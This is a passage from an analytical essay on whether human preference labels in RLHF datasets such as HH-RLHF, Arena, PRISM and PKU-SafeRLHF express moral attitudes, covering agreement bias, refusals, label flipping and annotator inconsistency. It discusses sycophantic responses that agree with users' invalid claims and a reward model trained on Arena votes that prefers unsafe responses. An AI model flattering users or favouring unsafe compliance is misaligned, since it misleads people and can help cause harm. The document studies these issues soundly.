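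| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is reasonable, because annotators should favour a response that agrees with a true statement. The grades are also rough. Any two of the three graders the researchers tried gave the same verdict on which response was more agreeable in only 54–61% of pairs, though all three found a positive overall gap in every dataset.

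The +23.4% figure on Arena for moral claims that the grader considered invalid stands out. Suppose a voter writes that there is nothing wrong with secretly reading a partner's messages, and picks the response that agrees. He may just enjoy being told that he is right. But if he believes the claim, he may pick that response because he thinks the other one is mistaken about right and wrong. He would then be acting on a moral view, though a bad one. Both motives produce the same label, so a researcher who counts it as a taste for flattery is assuming the voter's motive.

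The experiments also don't establish that people choose responses they wouldn't endorse. That would require people who prefer the flattering response but, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, wish on reflection that they didn't. The people who asked for truthfulness in the survey were different from those who chose the sycophantic AI in the experiment. Even the same person could consistently want accurate information from a model in general and sympathy from it after a bad day. To find people who don't endorse their choices, researchers would have to show them those choices and ask whether they stand by them.

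### Is preference data mostly about style?

In his RLHF Book, Lambert describes training on preferences as largely about the style of language and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. According to Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, the publisher's preview of one of the book's chapters, RLHF works in practice on "more tractable problems of style and performance" and doesn't attempt to resolve the full complexity of human values.

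This is largely right about the typical pair. The responses in standard datasets differ more in style than in values, and formatting and directness are among the best predictors of the choice in most of the datasets Movva and colleagues studied. But "performance" includes whether an answer is relevant, specific and correct, and the studies of predictive features give only a partial picture of this because Movva and colleagues left out questions with correct answers.

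Lambert's description fits some datasets worse than others. Training on HH-RLHF's labels reversed how a reward model treated harm and made eloquence less important. The researchers behind Community Alignment made sure that its responses differed in content. Arena's voters strongly dislike refusals, a preference that has little to do with style. How well the description fits therefore depends on how developers collect their data. Developers who want to learn about people's values can ask them to choose between responses that express different values.

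Even where Lambert is right, his claim is about how the responses differ and what models learn from the labels, not what the annotators would have objected to. Someone who hates lying will choose between two honest answers by their layout, because honesty gives her no reason to prefer either. If she picks the one with a list, her label supports the finding that people like lists but doesn't record that she hates lying.

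An average can also hide rare moral objections. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs. In 45,000 of them, one response has more formatting, and that response wins 27,000 times (60%) and loses 18,000 times. In 1,000 other pairs, one response helps to betray a confidence, and annotators reject it every time because they think betrayal is wrong. The response with more formatting then has 9,000 more wins than losses, while the response without betrayal has only 1,000 more. A researcher who ranks features by how much they help to predict the whole dataset will put formatting far ahead, although betrayal decided every comparison in which it occurred. With only 32 features available, there might not be a separate one for betrayal.

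Annotators may occasionally choose a format for moral reasons, but the regression counts such a choice as a preference for the format itself. For example, an annotator who compares two sets of instructions for giving medicine to a child may choose the numbered list because she thinks it irresponsible to bury the dose in the middle of a paragraph.

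## Comparisons about harm and moral controversy

Moral disapproval is most likely to affect a label when one response helps with something harmful and the other refuses, or when the user asks about a moral controversy such as abortion. Movva and colleagues found features that predict annotators' choices in both cases. But when requests are harmful, annotators favour refusals in some datasets and compliance in others, and an annotator may reject a harmful response for reasons other than disapproval.

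### Refusals in HH-RLHF and on Arena

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14% | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without swearing | +14% | 11% |
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31% | 16% |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21% | 22% |
| Arena | No sexual or intimate role-play or descriptions | −14% | 9% |

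Arena's voters and Anthropic's workers answered different questions, so these figures don't show that the voters care less about harm. Workers on the red-teaming task said which reply was more harmful, while Arena's voters say which reply to their own request they prefer. The same person could mark a plan for a bank robbery as the more harmful reply in the red-teaming task, then vote for a similar plan on Arena out of curiosity, without changing her mind about robbery.

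The requests also differ. In Movva and colleagues' examples of Arena's refusals, users mostly want sexual or gross-out fiction. One asks for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. Another wants a script about a cartoon character's indigestion, which a model declines to write partly because the character is a minor. Voters almost always chose the response that complied, even when it was very toxic. A voter who picks the cannibal interview may think a tasteless joke harms nobody, so the vote is weak evidence of their attitude to real violence.

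Some voters evidently wanted sexual content itself and were not just objecting to refusals. When Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal (8.8% of the data), the preference for sexual content remained as strong as before.

Still, people dislike being refused. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, describes an earlier analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 Arena votes, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%. Kireyev then compared conversations in which a model refused a request with ones in which the same model answered a nearly identical request, to estimate how much the refusal itself affects whether the user writes again. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again. The other six showed no clear effect.

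A user who leaves after a refusal may be annoyed or may have gone to look for the answer elsewhere, and neither requires a moral view about refusing. Staying does not show approval either, since some users stay to try the same request again.

### Flipping a thousand labels

A reward model trained on Arena's votes can learn to prefer unsafe responses. Movva and colleagues trained one and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It chose the safe response 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then found the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects such as mathematics.

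Flipping labels has a larger effect than deleting them. Suppose 100 voters see the same pair, and 90 choose the response that complies over the one that refuses. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes alone gives the compliant response a lead of log(90/10), or about 2.2. If a developer deletes the votes, they no longer favour either response. If the developer flips them, the refusal gets the lead of 2.2, as though 90 people had chosen it.

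The flipped labels are best understood as the researchers' own view that refusing was right in pairs like these. They don't represent the voters' attitudes, and no second group judged the pairs. The higher score shows that the reward model now more often matches the judgments of the people who wrote the benchmark, but it isn't independent evidence that the refusals were morally better.

Whether flipping labels is legitimate depends on the voters' role, as in Coyne's account of annotation. If the voters were applying the developer's standard, the developer would be correcting their mistakes, but Arena's voters were never given such a standard. If they were representing the public, the developer would be overruling them. A developer can still have good reason to do so, since a response may harm people who have no vote, but should then describe the new labels as a policy decision rather than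 as human preferences.

The same change affects model rankings. Arena's votes also produce Elo scores, which rate models on a common scale by how often they win. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores with the flipped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, which nearly doubles its odds of beating an opponent whose score stays the same.

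### Abortion and religion in PRISM

PRISM's participants chose their own controversial topics and preferred models that engaged with those topics. The table gives some of the effects Movva and colleagues found.

| Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive information in answer to a question about abortion | +11% | 4% |
| Neutral, relevant discussion of religion | +9% | 6% |
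| Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9% | 10% |
| Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8% | 22% |
| Refusal to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
| Neutral, informational tone that avoids personal opinions | −8% | 24% |
| Failure to present both sides' arguments | 0% | 12% |

Movva and colleagues conclude that participants want a model to respond, but with the right amount of balance, and prefer responses with several viewpoints. The last two rows fit this conclusion less well, because participants favoured one kind of neutral tone and disfavoured another, and leaving out one side's arguments made no difference on average. The result about refusing to take a stance is better supported, because it agrees with participants' strong general preference for informative answers over brief ones and refusals.

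A participant who prefers a neutral answer about abortion may hold a norm for how AI systems should behave. She might enjoy a friend's firm opinions but think that a model used by millions of people shouldn't push them all towards one side. She would object to a model that gave strangers one-sided answers even if she never used it. Another participant may just find strong opinions tiresome. He would prefer a neutral answer from a friend too, and wouldn't care what answers other people got from the model.

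A third possibility is that the participant considers a definitive answer inaccurate because the question is open. Many participants also presumably disliked definitive opinions only when they disagreed with them. A researcher could test this by showing participants definitive answers they agree with. Those who still prefer the neutral answer aren't just reacting to disagreement. The researcher could then ask them whether the model should give the definitive answer to someone who requests it. Participants who think models shouldn't influence moral opinion have a reason to say no, but those who just like neutral answers don't.

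Even a norm about how AI systems should behave may not be a moral norm. People expect referees not to cheer, for example, and they may find an occasional cheer unprofessional without thinking it immoral. A participant's norm for AI systems seems more like a moral one if the participant thinks that breaking it would harm public debate and blames whoever is responsible.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

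When annotators give one overall verdict, a harmful response can win because it is useful. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, avoided this by asking annotators separately which response in a pair was more helpful and which was less harmful. Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 19 categories of harm that include violence, privacy violation and animal abuse.

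Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, describe a case in which the labels for helpfulness and harm should favour different responses. A user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns of the legal risks, while the other gives a fuller and better organised answer. They expect annotators to mark the fuller answer as more helpful and the refusal as less harmful. An annotator who could give only one overall preference would have to choose between these judgements.

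The safe and unsafe marks also provide something that comparisons can't, a fixed zero. Dai and colleagues used such marks to train a "cost model", which scores how harmful a response is. For a response with cost C, the model gives

P(marked unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

Suppose two responses have costs of 2.0 and 0.9. The difference of 1.1 gives a 75% chance that annotators will call the first more harmful, and the formula gives an 88% chance that they will mark the first unsafe and a 71% chance for the second. If a developer subtracts 2.9 from both costs, the chance that annotators will call the first more harmful is still 75%, but the chances of an unsafe mark fall to 29% and 12%. The safety marks can therefore distinguish a pair of bad responses from a pair of acceptable ones.

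Dai and colleagues then train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the harmfulness score of its responses below a limit. This resembles the common moral view that some acts are ruled out however useful they are. But it is hard to guarantee that every response stays below the limit, so they limit the average score instead, and many very safe answers can make up for a dangerous one. Someone who thinks it wrong to help a murderer would still object, however many harmless answers the model gave to other people.

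Labelling harm separately keeps usefulness out of the judgement about harm, but it doesn't show that the annotator minds the harm. Ji and colleagues' guidelines for annotators count a list of swear words as unsafe and class private discussion of "reactionary topics" as a minor threat to national security. An annotator can apply both rules without objecting to the swearing or the discussion. The researchers also told annotators to withdraw comparisons that depend only on personal preference. This should exclude many mere likings, but annotators still judge the remaining comparisons by the researchers' standard, which they may not share.

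Quality checks push labels further towards that standard. Ji and colleagues showed annotators GPT-4's suggested labels and reasoning, and checked that finished batches were at least 85% consistent with the researchers' own judgements. For the earlier project, Dai and colleagues kept only the roughly 70 of 200 candidates who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. People seldom call instructions for murder helpful in ordinary life, and Dai and colleagues report that workers could find it hard to understand helpfulness and harmlessness as separate dimensions.

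In a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with one overall verdict per pair, Movva and colleagues found that fulfilling a harmful request lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, compared with 14 in HH-RLHF. The PKU-SafeRLHF annotators may have disapproved more strongly, but they also had more detailed guidelines and saw prompts written to provoke harmful answers. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of HH-RLHF, reports gaps in that dataset's coverage and problems with its concept of harm, so the two figures may measure different things.

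### How UltraFeedback combines helpfulness and safety

UltraFeedback has no human harm labels. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that it contains about 64,000 instructions, each with four responses scored by GPT-4. In the version commonly used for training, the highest-scoring response counts as chosen, and one of the other three, picked at random, counts as rejected. No human annotator expressed disapproval, so the labels can reflect human attitudes only indirectly, through what GPT-4 learned from people and through the instructions it received.

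GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but not safety. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed. A clear explanation could score well on all four criteria, while a refusal would score badly on instruction-following. The explanation would then become the chosen response, although nobody had weighed the neighbour's interests.

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) rescored 500 random pairs to test whether such conflicts affect the labels. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with UltraFeedback's choice 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer trained to judge safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels reflect a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal measure of quality.

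That is plausible, but the safety scorer agreed with the label in 226 pairs, only 24 fewer than the 250 expected by chance. In most random pairs, safety is probably not at issue, and the scores may reflect accidental features of the text. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the label favours the helpful response when helpfulness and safety really conflict. A researcher could measure this by selecting pairs in which one response is clearly dangerous and the other clearly less useful.

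### Rival readings of a harm label

In the earlier example, a landlord wants a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving. One response is an obscene and threatening letter, and the other is a refusal. An annotator marks the letter as more harmful. She may think it wrong to threaten the tenant, but she may also be disgusted by the obscenities, worried about what will happen if someone sends the letter, or applying a rule against threats. A researcher could vary the case to test which of these explains the label.

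| Reading | Change to the case | What the annotator would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust at the text | Rewrite the threat in polite language | Stop objecting |
| Fear of consequences | Make clear that nobody can ever send the letter | Stop objecting |
| Rule-following | Reverse the rule about threats | Mark the other response |
| Moral disapproval | Make any of these changes | Often still object |

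Disgust probably explains part of the data. In HH-RLHF, avoiding profanity raises a response's win rate by 14 points, and so does avoiding harmful or unethical advice. Some people think swearing is morally wrong, but few think it is as bad as helping someone commit a crime. The size of an effect is therefore a poor guide to how strongly annotators morally disapprove. Polite versions of harmful responses and disgusting stories that hurt nobody would help to separate disgust from moral disapproval.

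Fear is harder to separate from disapproval, because harm is one of the usual grounds for judging an act wrong. An annotator who thinks the letter is wrong only because it would terrify the tenant may also stop objecting once she learns that nobody can send it. Asking her whose loss she has in mind and whom she blames would be more informative. If she is worried that the tenant will sue the company, an assurance that the company can't be liable should satisfy her. If she would think less of anyone who knowingly wrote the letter, she has the hostility that Björnsson and McPherson associate with judgements of wrongness.

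Rule-following is the easiest explanation to test and probably the most important for paid work. Comparing HH-RLHF with Arena can't test it, because they differ in their annotators, prompts and models as well as in the question annotators were asked. A researcher would need to give the same people the same pairs twice, once with a company's guidelines and once with a request for their own view. If an annotator's label changes, the one she gave under the guidelines probably reflected them more than her own convictions. An unchanged label would show only that she agrees with the guidelines, and she might agree out of disgust or fear rather than moral conviction.

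### What the annotator disapproves of

An annotator who morally disapproves may think that such a letter shouldn't exist, that the model shouldn't have written it, that the landlord shouldn't have asked for it, or that the company shouldn't have released a model that writes threats. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant describe safety labels as generally confusing and observe that there is no clear correct answer to what a language model should do. Some of the confusion may arise because a label doesn't record what the annotator objects to.

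Comparisons are especially bad at revealing disapproval of the request, because both responses answer the same request. If the annotator's objection to the landlord makes both responses seem worse by the same amount, it doesn't change which one she prefers. It can affect the label only if one response helps him more than the other, or criticises him in a way she likes.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 participants requests from users with innocent or malicious motives. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. Participants read a response that complied fully, refused or gave only general information. They rated its ethical appropriateness, judged what the model should have done, and reported how satisfied or frustrated they felt.

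The user's motive made almost no difference, even to the ethical ratings. Participants preferred full compliance whether the purpose was innocent or malicious, and their ratings depended mostly on whether the response matched what they expected. But this doesn't show that they approved of the malicious users. The requests looked harmless on their own, and a participant could reasonably think the model did nothing wrong by answering, since it couldn't know the user's purpose. Zheng and colleagues would have needed to ask separately what participants thought of the user. Participants were also role-playing, and may not have taken the malicious motive seriously.

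Gibbard's account, which ties wrongness to guilt, makes disapproval of the model itself harder to interpret. An annotator who doesn't believe that a language model can feel guilt may say that the model did wrong but direct her resentment at the landlord or the company. A researcher could ask her who, if anyone, owes the tenant an apology.

Voters can also prefer the response that researchers call unsafe because they object to company policy. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), refusals contain moral judgements that reflect values AI systems were programmed with or learned. A voter on Arena may vote against a refusal because he thinks it wrong for a company to decide which stories adults can read. His objection may have every mark of a moral attitude, including resentment of the company, but his label is the same as that of someone who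 only wanted the story.

The same work notes that users generally prefer refusals that include an explanation and suggest alternatives, so some votes against refusals may be objections to curtness. A researcher could show the voter a courteous refusal and ask whether he would accept it if a technical fault had caused it. If he minds the company's refusal but not the fault, he is probably objecting to the company's judgement and not just to going without his story.

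## Whether annotators have settled attitudes at all

An annotator who marks response B as better than response A may disapprove of A, dislike its tone or be following a rule. She may instead have no opinion about either and pick B only because she has to choose one to continue. Her label then reflects neither a moral attitude nor a liking. Survey researchers have worried about answers like this since the 1960s.

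### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions and that most of the others answered more or less at random. According to a biographical article, *Philip Converse*, he called these unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay.

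If a share s of people have a settled opinion and everyone else tosses a coin, the proportion who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

For 13 people in 20, s is 0.3, so only 30% would have a settled opinion. But Converse also found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers about it. *Belief systems today*, a later reassessment of his work, recommends giving attitudes held with conviction at least as much attention as non-attitudes.

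People can also form a real preference while answering. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that people often do this instead of consulting an existing preference. Its evidence includes preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite answers. For example, people may choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the chance of the large one. In an experiment that Wu cites, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

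A constructed preference may not last long. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they made a decision but returned to their starting point within a week, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment.

### Identical replies with different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in data from PRISM, whose participants rated models' replies with a slider that recorded scores from 1 to 100. They compared pairs of scores that the same person gave to replies to similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 19.9%. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same, and the researchers sorted these 44 by hand into four categories.

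| Category | What lies behind the ratings | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | 25 (57%) | A reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A preference built from whatever stands out at the time | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or carelessness | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
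| Genuine preference, not fully formed | A real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

All 44 cases were in the sample because their ratings differed, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't necessarily hold for all annotations. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. Each case is also a pair of ratings, so the greeting with three different scores probably accounts for three of the 44.

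The classification depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They couldn't imagine one about a greeting, so they classed all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes, although people can find a greeting too chirpy. The close match between content and category therefore mostly follows from how they applied their scheme, though they treat it as evidence for the scheme. The other seven non-attitudes concern factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases concern matters of value, and none of those is a non-attitude, so the PRISM cases include nobody who clearly lacked an attitude on a moral question.

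Some of the identical replies may also have appeared on screen together. Kirk and colleagues explain that after the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two replies from the same model to each message. A model can easily write the same polite sentence twice, and a participant who gave the two copies different scores may have thought she had to pick a winner. The task took about 70 minutes, so even separate ratings of the same reply were probably close together in time.

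The 19.9% figure is uncertain for other reasons. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, and someone who scores a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 40 is not being inconsistent. In an appendix, the rate is 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, with the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool. The main results also include an average difference of 23.7 points across all candidate pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 19.9%. Even if every consistent pair differed by 14 points, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by about 63 on average, but the 44 identical cases averaged 35.

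### Similar requests with different ratings

Judgements of harm are closer to moral judgements than ratings of greetings are. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts among these prompts. In 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%), the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points. One person rated one request about a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a similar request 0.

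However, Li and colleagues created their prompts by asking a language model for 11 versions of each original, from completely harmless to clearly harmful. Two similar prompts may therefore deserve different ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves thought that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they expected, so these annotators had noticed a real difference between the prompts.

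The three pairs treated as equivalent provide better evidence. In these pairs, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. The share was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of bank executives and 24% for the reactor requests. In the other four pairs, people rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of comparisons. Overall, 78 of the 673 comparisons (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and seven pairs are too few to generalise from. Still, wording seems to have strongly affected some people's judgements.

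These people may still have had an attitude to the harm. An annotator who doesn't know the technical vocabulary may not realise that both reactor requests are for the same thing. She may strongly oppose sabotaging reactors but have misunderstood one of the prompts.

### Are stricter annotators more consistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the overall verdict on what is harmful. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

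inconsistency = (variance of her ratings within the theme) / (variance of the same number of her ratings picked at random)

Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others. The researchers simulated majority votes on whether each prompt was harmful, repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and using 50 as the cutoff. They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, however, they report that 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when only the more consistent annotators voted, and another 11 changed when only the less consistent ones voted. Together these make 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine the two counts.

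An annotator who rates everything near 100 might look consistent just because her ratings hardly vary. Dividing by her own baseline corrects for this, because her randomly picked ratings hardly vary either. But someone who gives harmless prompts low ratings and rates everything in a harmful theme near the top could still look consistent within that theme.

Suppose two annotators rate five prompts about privacy, each more serious than the last. One gives 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, a variance of 14. The other gives 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, a variance of 450. If the baseline is 900 for both, their inconsistency scores are about 0.02 and 0.5. The second annotator scores as more than 30 times as inconsistent, although her ratings rise with the seriousness of the prompts, as they should. Universalizability requires the same verdict in similar cases, but two prompts about privacy can be very different.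 The link between consistency and strictness may therefore arise partly because rating a whole topic near the top produces both high ratings and low variance.

### Choosing again

PRISM and PluriHarms collected ratings, but developers mostly train on choices, and Slovic's preference reversals are a reason not to assume that the two agree. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back and had them both rate and rank four models after the same conversations. The ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of trials, far more than the 25% expected from guessing, but many people still rated one model highest and ranked another first.

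*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of repeated choices. After three days, ten people repeated 75 comparisons in which they had preferred one response, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

On Converse's model, 68% agreement would mean that people had a settled preference in only 36% of the comparisons, or somewhat more, since they could also answer "about the same" the second time. But the same result would occur if people leaned towards one response in every comparison and chose it 80% of the time:

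0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

On that interpretation everyone has a real but weak preference, so there are no non-attitudes. A third round of choices wouldn't distinguish the two models, because both predict that people would make the same choice all three times in 52% of comparisons. With a fourth round, they predict the same choice all four times in 44% and 41% of comparisons, a difference too small for a study of ten people to detect.

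One of the main objections to Ghafouri and colleagues is that statistical models of noise can already handle unreliable answers, for instance by adding a number for each annotator's reliability to the Bradley–Terry formula. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from. But they reply that a single measure of noise hides the difference between non-attitudes, which developers should exclude, and constructed preferences, which developers should respond to by asking better questions. The remedies do differ, but a developer may not be able to tell which one to use from repeated choices alone. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent annotators lean towards permissiveness, which standard noise models don't account for, but this argument depends on their questionable measure of inconsistency.

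Another objection is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently. But they don't give figures for the attention checks, and carelessness could also vary with content, since people are more likely to skim a greeting than an answer about abortion.

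A developer who cares only about averages may not mind if individual annotators are erratic. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbots' responses, repeatedly split its annotations into random halves and found that the overall preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. But a reproducible average can be misleading about individuals. If 40 of 100 annotators firmly prefer A and the other 60 choose at random, A gets about 70 votes, as it would if everyone mildly preferred it. Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of wording if most annotators react to it in the same way.

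People's general views about AI may be more stable than their verdicts on particular replies. In PRISM-X, 92% of the 530 participants agreed that their own 2023 description of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences two years later, by which time many had started using language models daily. This is an easy test, because Kirk and colleagues showed participants the description before asking, and Wu's participants readily defended choices they had never made. Asking people to write a new description before seeing the old one would be a stricter test.

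Developers could learn more by repeating some comparisons in ordinary annotation work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats would identify people who answer at random, but not people who consistently misunderstand the question.

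### Can a moral attitude be unstable?

A moral attitude doesn't have to be stable over time. Suppose a man watches a film about slaughterhouses and comes to think that eating meat is wrong. He refuses his dinner, argues with his brother about it, and feels guilty about the meat he had at lunch. A week later he is eating meat again and sees nothing wrong with it. For those few days he had all the marks of a moral attitude, and it would be strange to deny that he made a moral judgement just because it didn't last. Stability isn't enough to make an attitude moral either, since someone can prefer bulleted lists all their life.

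A judgement formed on the spot can be moral too. Hardly any annotator will have thought about response A's message to the parents before she reads it, but she may judge it as she does because she has cared about keeping confidences for years. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a constructed preference as one that people assemble from whatever stands out, which could be the betrayal or the cheerful tone. Wu also cites Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgements arise from quick, automatic evaluations and that people mostly find their reasons afterwards. If Haidt is even roughly right, requiring people to have deliberated beforehand would exclude most moral judgements.

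An annotator's choices can also be unstable even when her attitudes are stable. She may care about keeping the sister's confidence and also think that parents shouldn't be the last to know. If she has never decided which matters more, she might choose B on Monday and A on Thursday, depending on whom she thinks of first. She is ambivalent, which is different from having no attitude. The political scientist Zaller, who developed an influential theory of how people answer surveys, later concluded that he had understated the force of opinions that people may be unable to express when surveyed. Some annotators may have moral attitudes of this kind that don't show in their labels.

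Sincerity is a stricter requirement than stability. On an expressivist view, someone who sincerely calls a response wrong must have the attitude she is expressing. An annotator who picks B only to reach the next page expresses no attitude to either response. An annotator who starts to disapprove of A while reading it, and picks B for that reason, is sincere even if she had no view a minute earlier.

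Endorsement requires a little more than sincerity, because a considered view has to survive some reflection. It need not survive new reasons, and someone who changes her mind for a reason may have been sincere before. A researcher could show the annotator that she chose B on Monday and A on Thursday, and ask her to explain the change. A different mood is enough to explain a change of taste. But if she thought on Monday that sending the message was wrong, universalizability requires her to give up one of the verdicts or say what had changed. She would also have to explain the change if she had only been predicting the sister's reaction, so the researcher would still have to ask what she thought was at stake.

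## Asking for moral judgements directly

A researcher could ask an annotator directly whether she thinks it wrong to send the cheerful message about the sister's pregnancy. Psychologists and AI researchers have tried several questions of this kind. The answers differ from ordinary preferences, and each question captures some marks of a moral attitude but misses others.

### Moral and practical questions about the same acts

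Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012), in *The Importance of Moral Construal*, tested whether the wording of a question changes how people evaluate an act. In their first experiment, 44 students rated 104 acts, such as recycling and shoplifting. They rated a random half of the acts on how morally wrong or right it would be for them to do each one, and the other half on how good or bad doing each one would be for them personally. After each rating, they said how many other people should do the same, from nobody to everybody.

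Moral ratings predicted the answers about other people more strongly than practical ratings did, with coefficients of 0.93 and 0.83. In the third experiment, 145 students rated the same acts twice, once morally and once in another way, and the question changed unpredictably from one act to the next. The coefficient was 0.72 for moral ratings, 0.61 for practical ratings and 0.56 for ratings of pleasantness. People therefore generalise most readily to others from moral judgements, and least readily from how much they would enjoy an act themselves.

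The difference is real but modest. Someone who thinks a flu shot is good for her usually also thinks most people should have one, so a universal answer is only weak evidence that she was thinking morally. Moral ratings were also more extreme. In the third experiment, their average squared distance from the mean was 5.10, compared with 4.64 for the other ratings. Taking square roots puts a typical moral rating about 2.26 points from the mean and a typical non-moral one about 2.15, on a seven-point scale. That gap is too small to show which kind of judgement a particular annotator had made.

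The experiments are more useful for showing that people can evaluate one act in two ways within seconds. An annotator could report both that response A would be convenient for the user and that sending it would be wrong, whereas a single preference label forces her to combine these judgements. It is less clear that AI annotators can keep the two questions separate. *Value Entanglement* (2026) describes similar paired questions for language models, about the morality of acts and the grammar of sentences, and reports that some models conflate different kinds of good.

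### Describing an act and judging a violation

Anthropic's red-teaming workers marked the more harmful of two replies, which is closer to describing a reply than to condemning it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) show in *Judging facts, judging norms* that this difference can matter even when it seems purely verbal. They invented four codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, and collected 2,000 images or short texts for each. One group of paid workers recorded whether each item had any of three features, such as high skin exposure in an outfit, and the researchers counted a report of at least one feature as a violation. Another group read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. Twenty people from each group labelled each item.

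Asking workers to describe features identified more violations than the other method did, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods should agree, because the rules prohibited only the features being described. Among the meals people disagreed about most, 63% received significantly different labels from the two groups of workers.

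Errors in reporting individual features could explain some of this gap. If people wrongly report each of three features 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of items with none of those features will count as violations. However, people who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, and it made no significant difference whether they gave their verdict before or after considering the features. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly finding that a dog violates a rule may get its owner into trouble, whereas wrongly calling the dog large is only a factual mistake.

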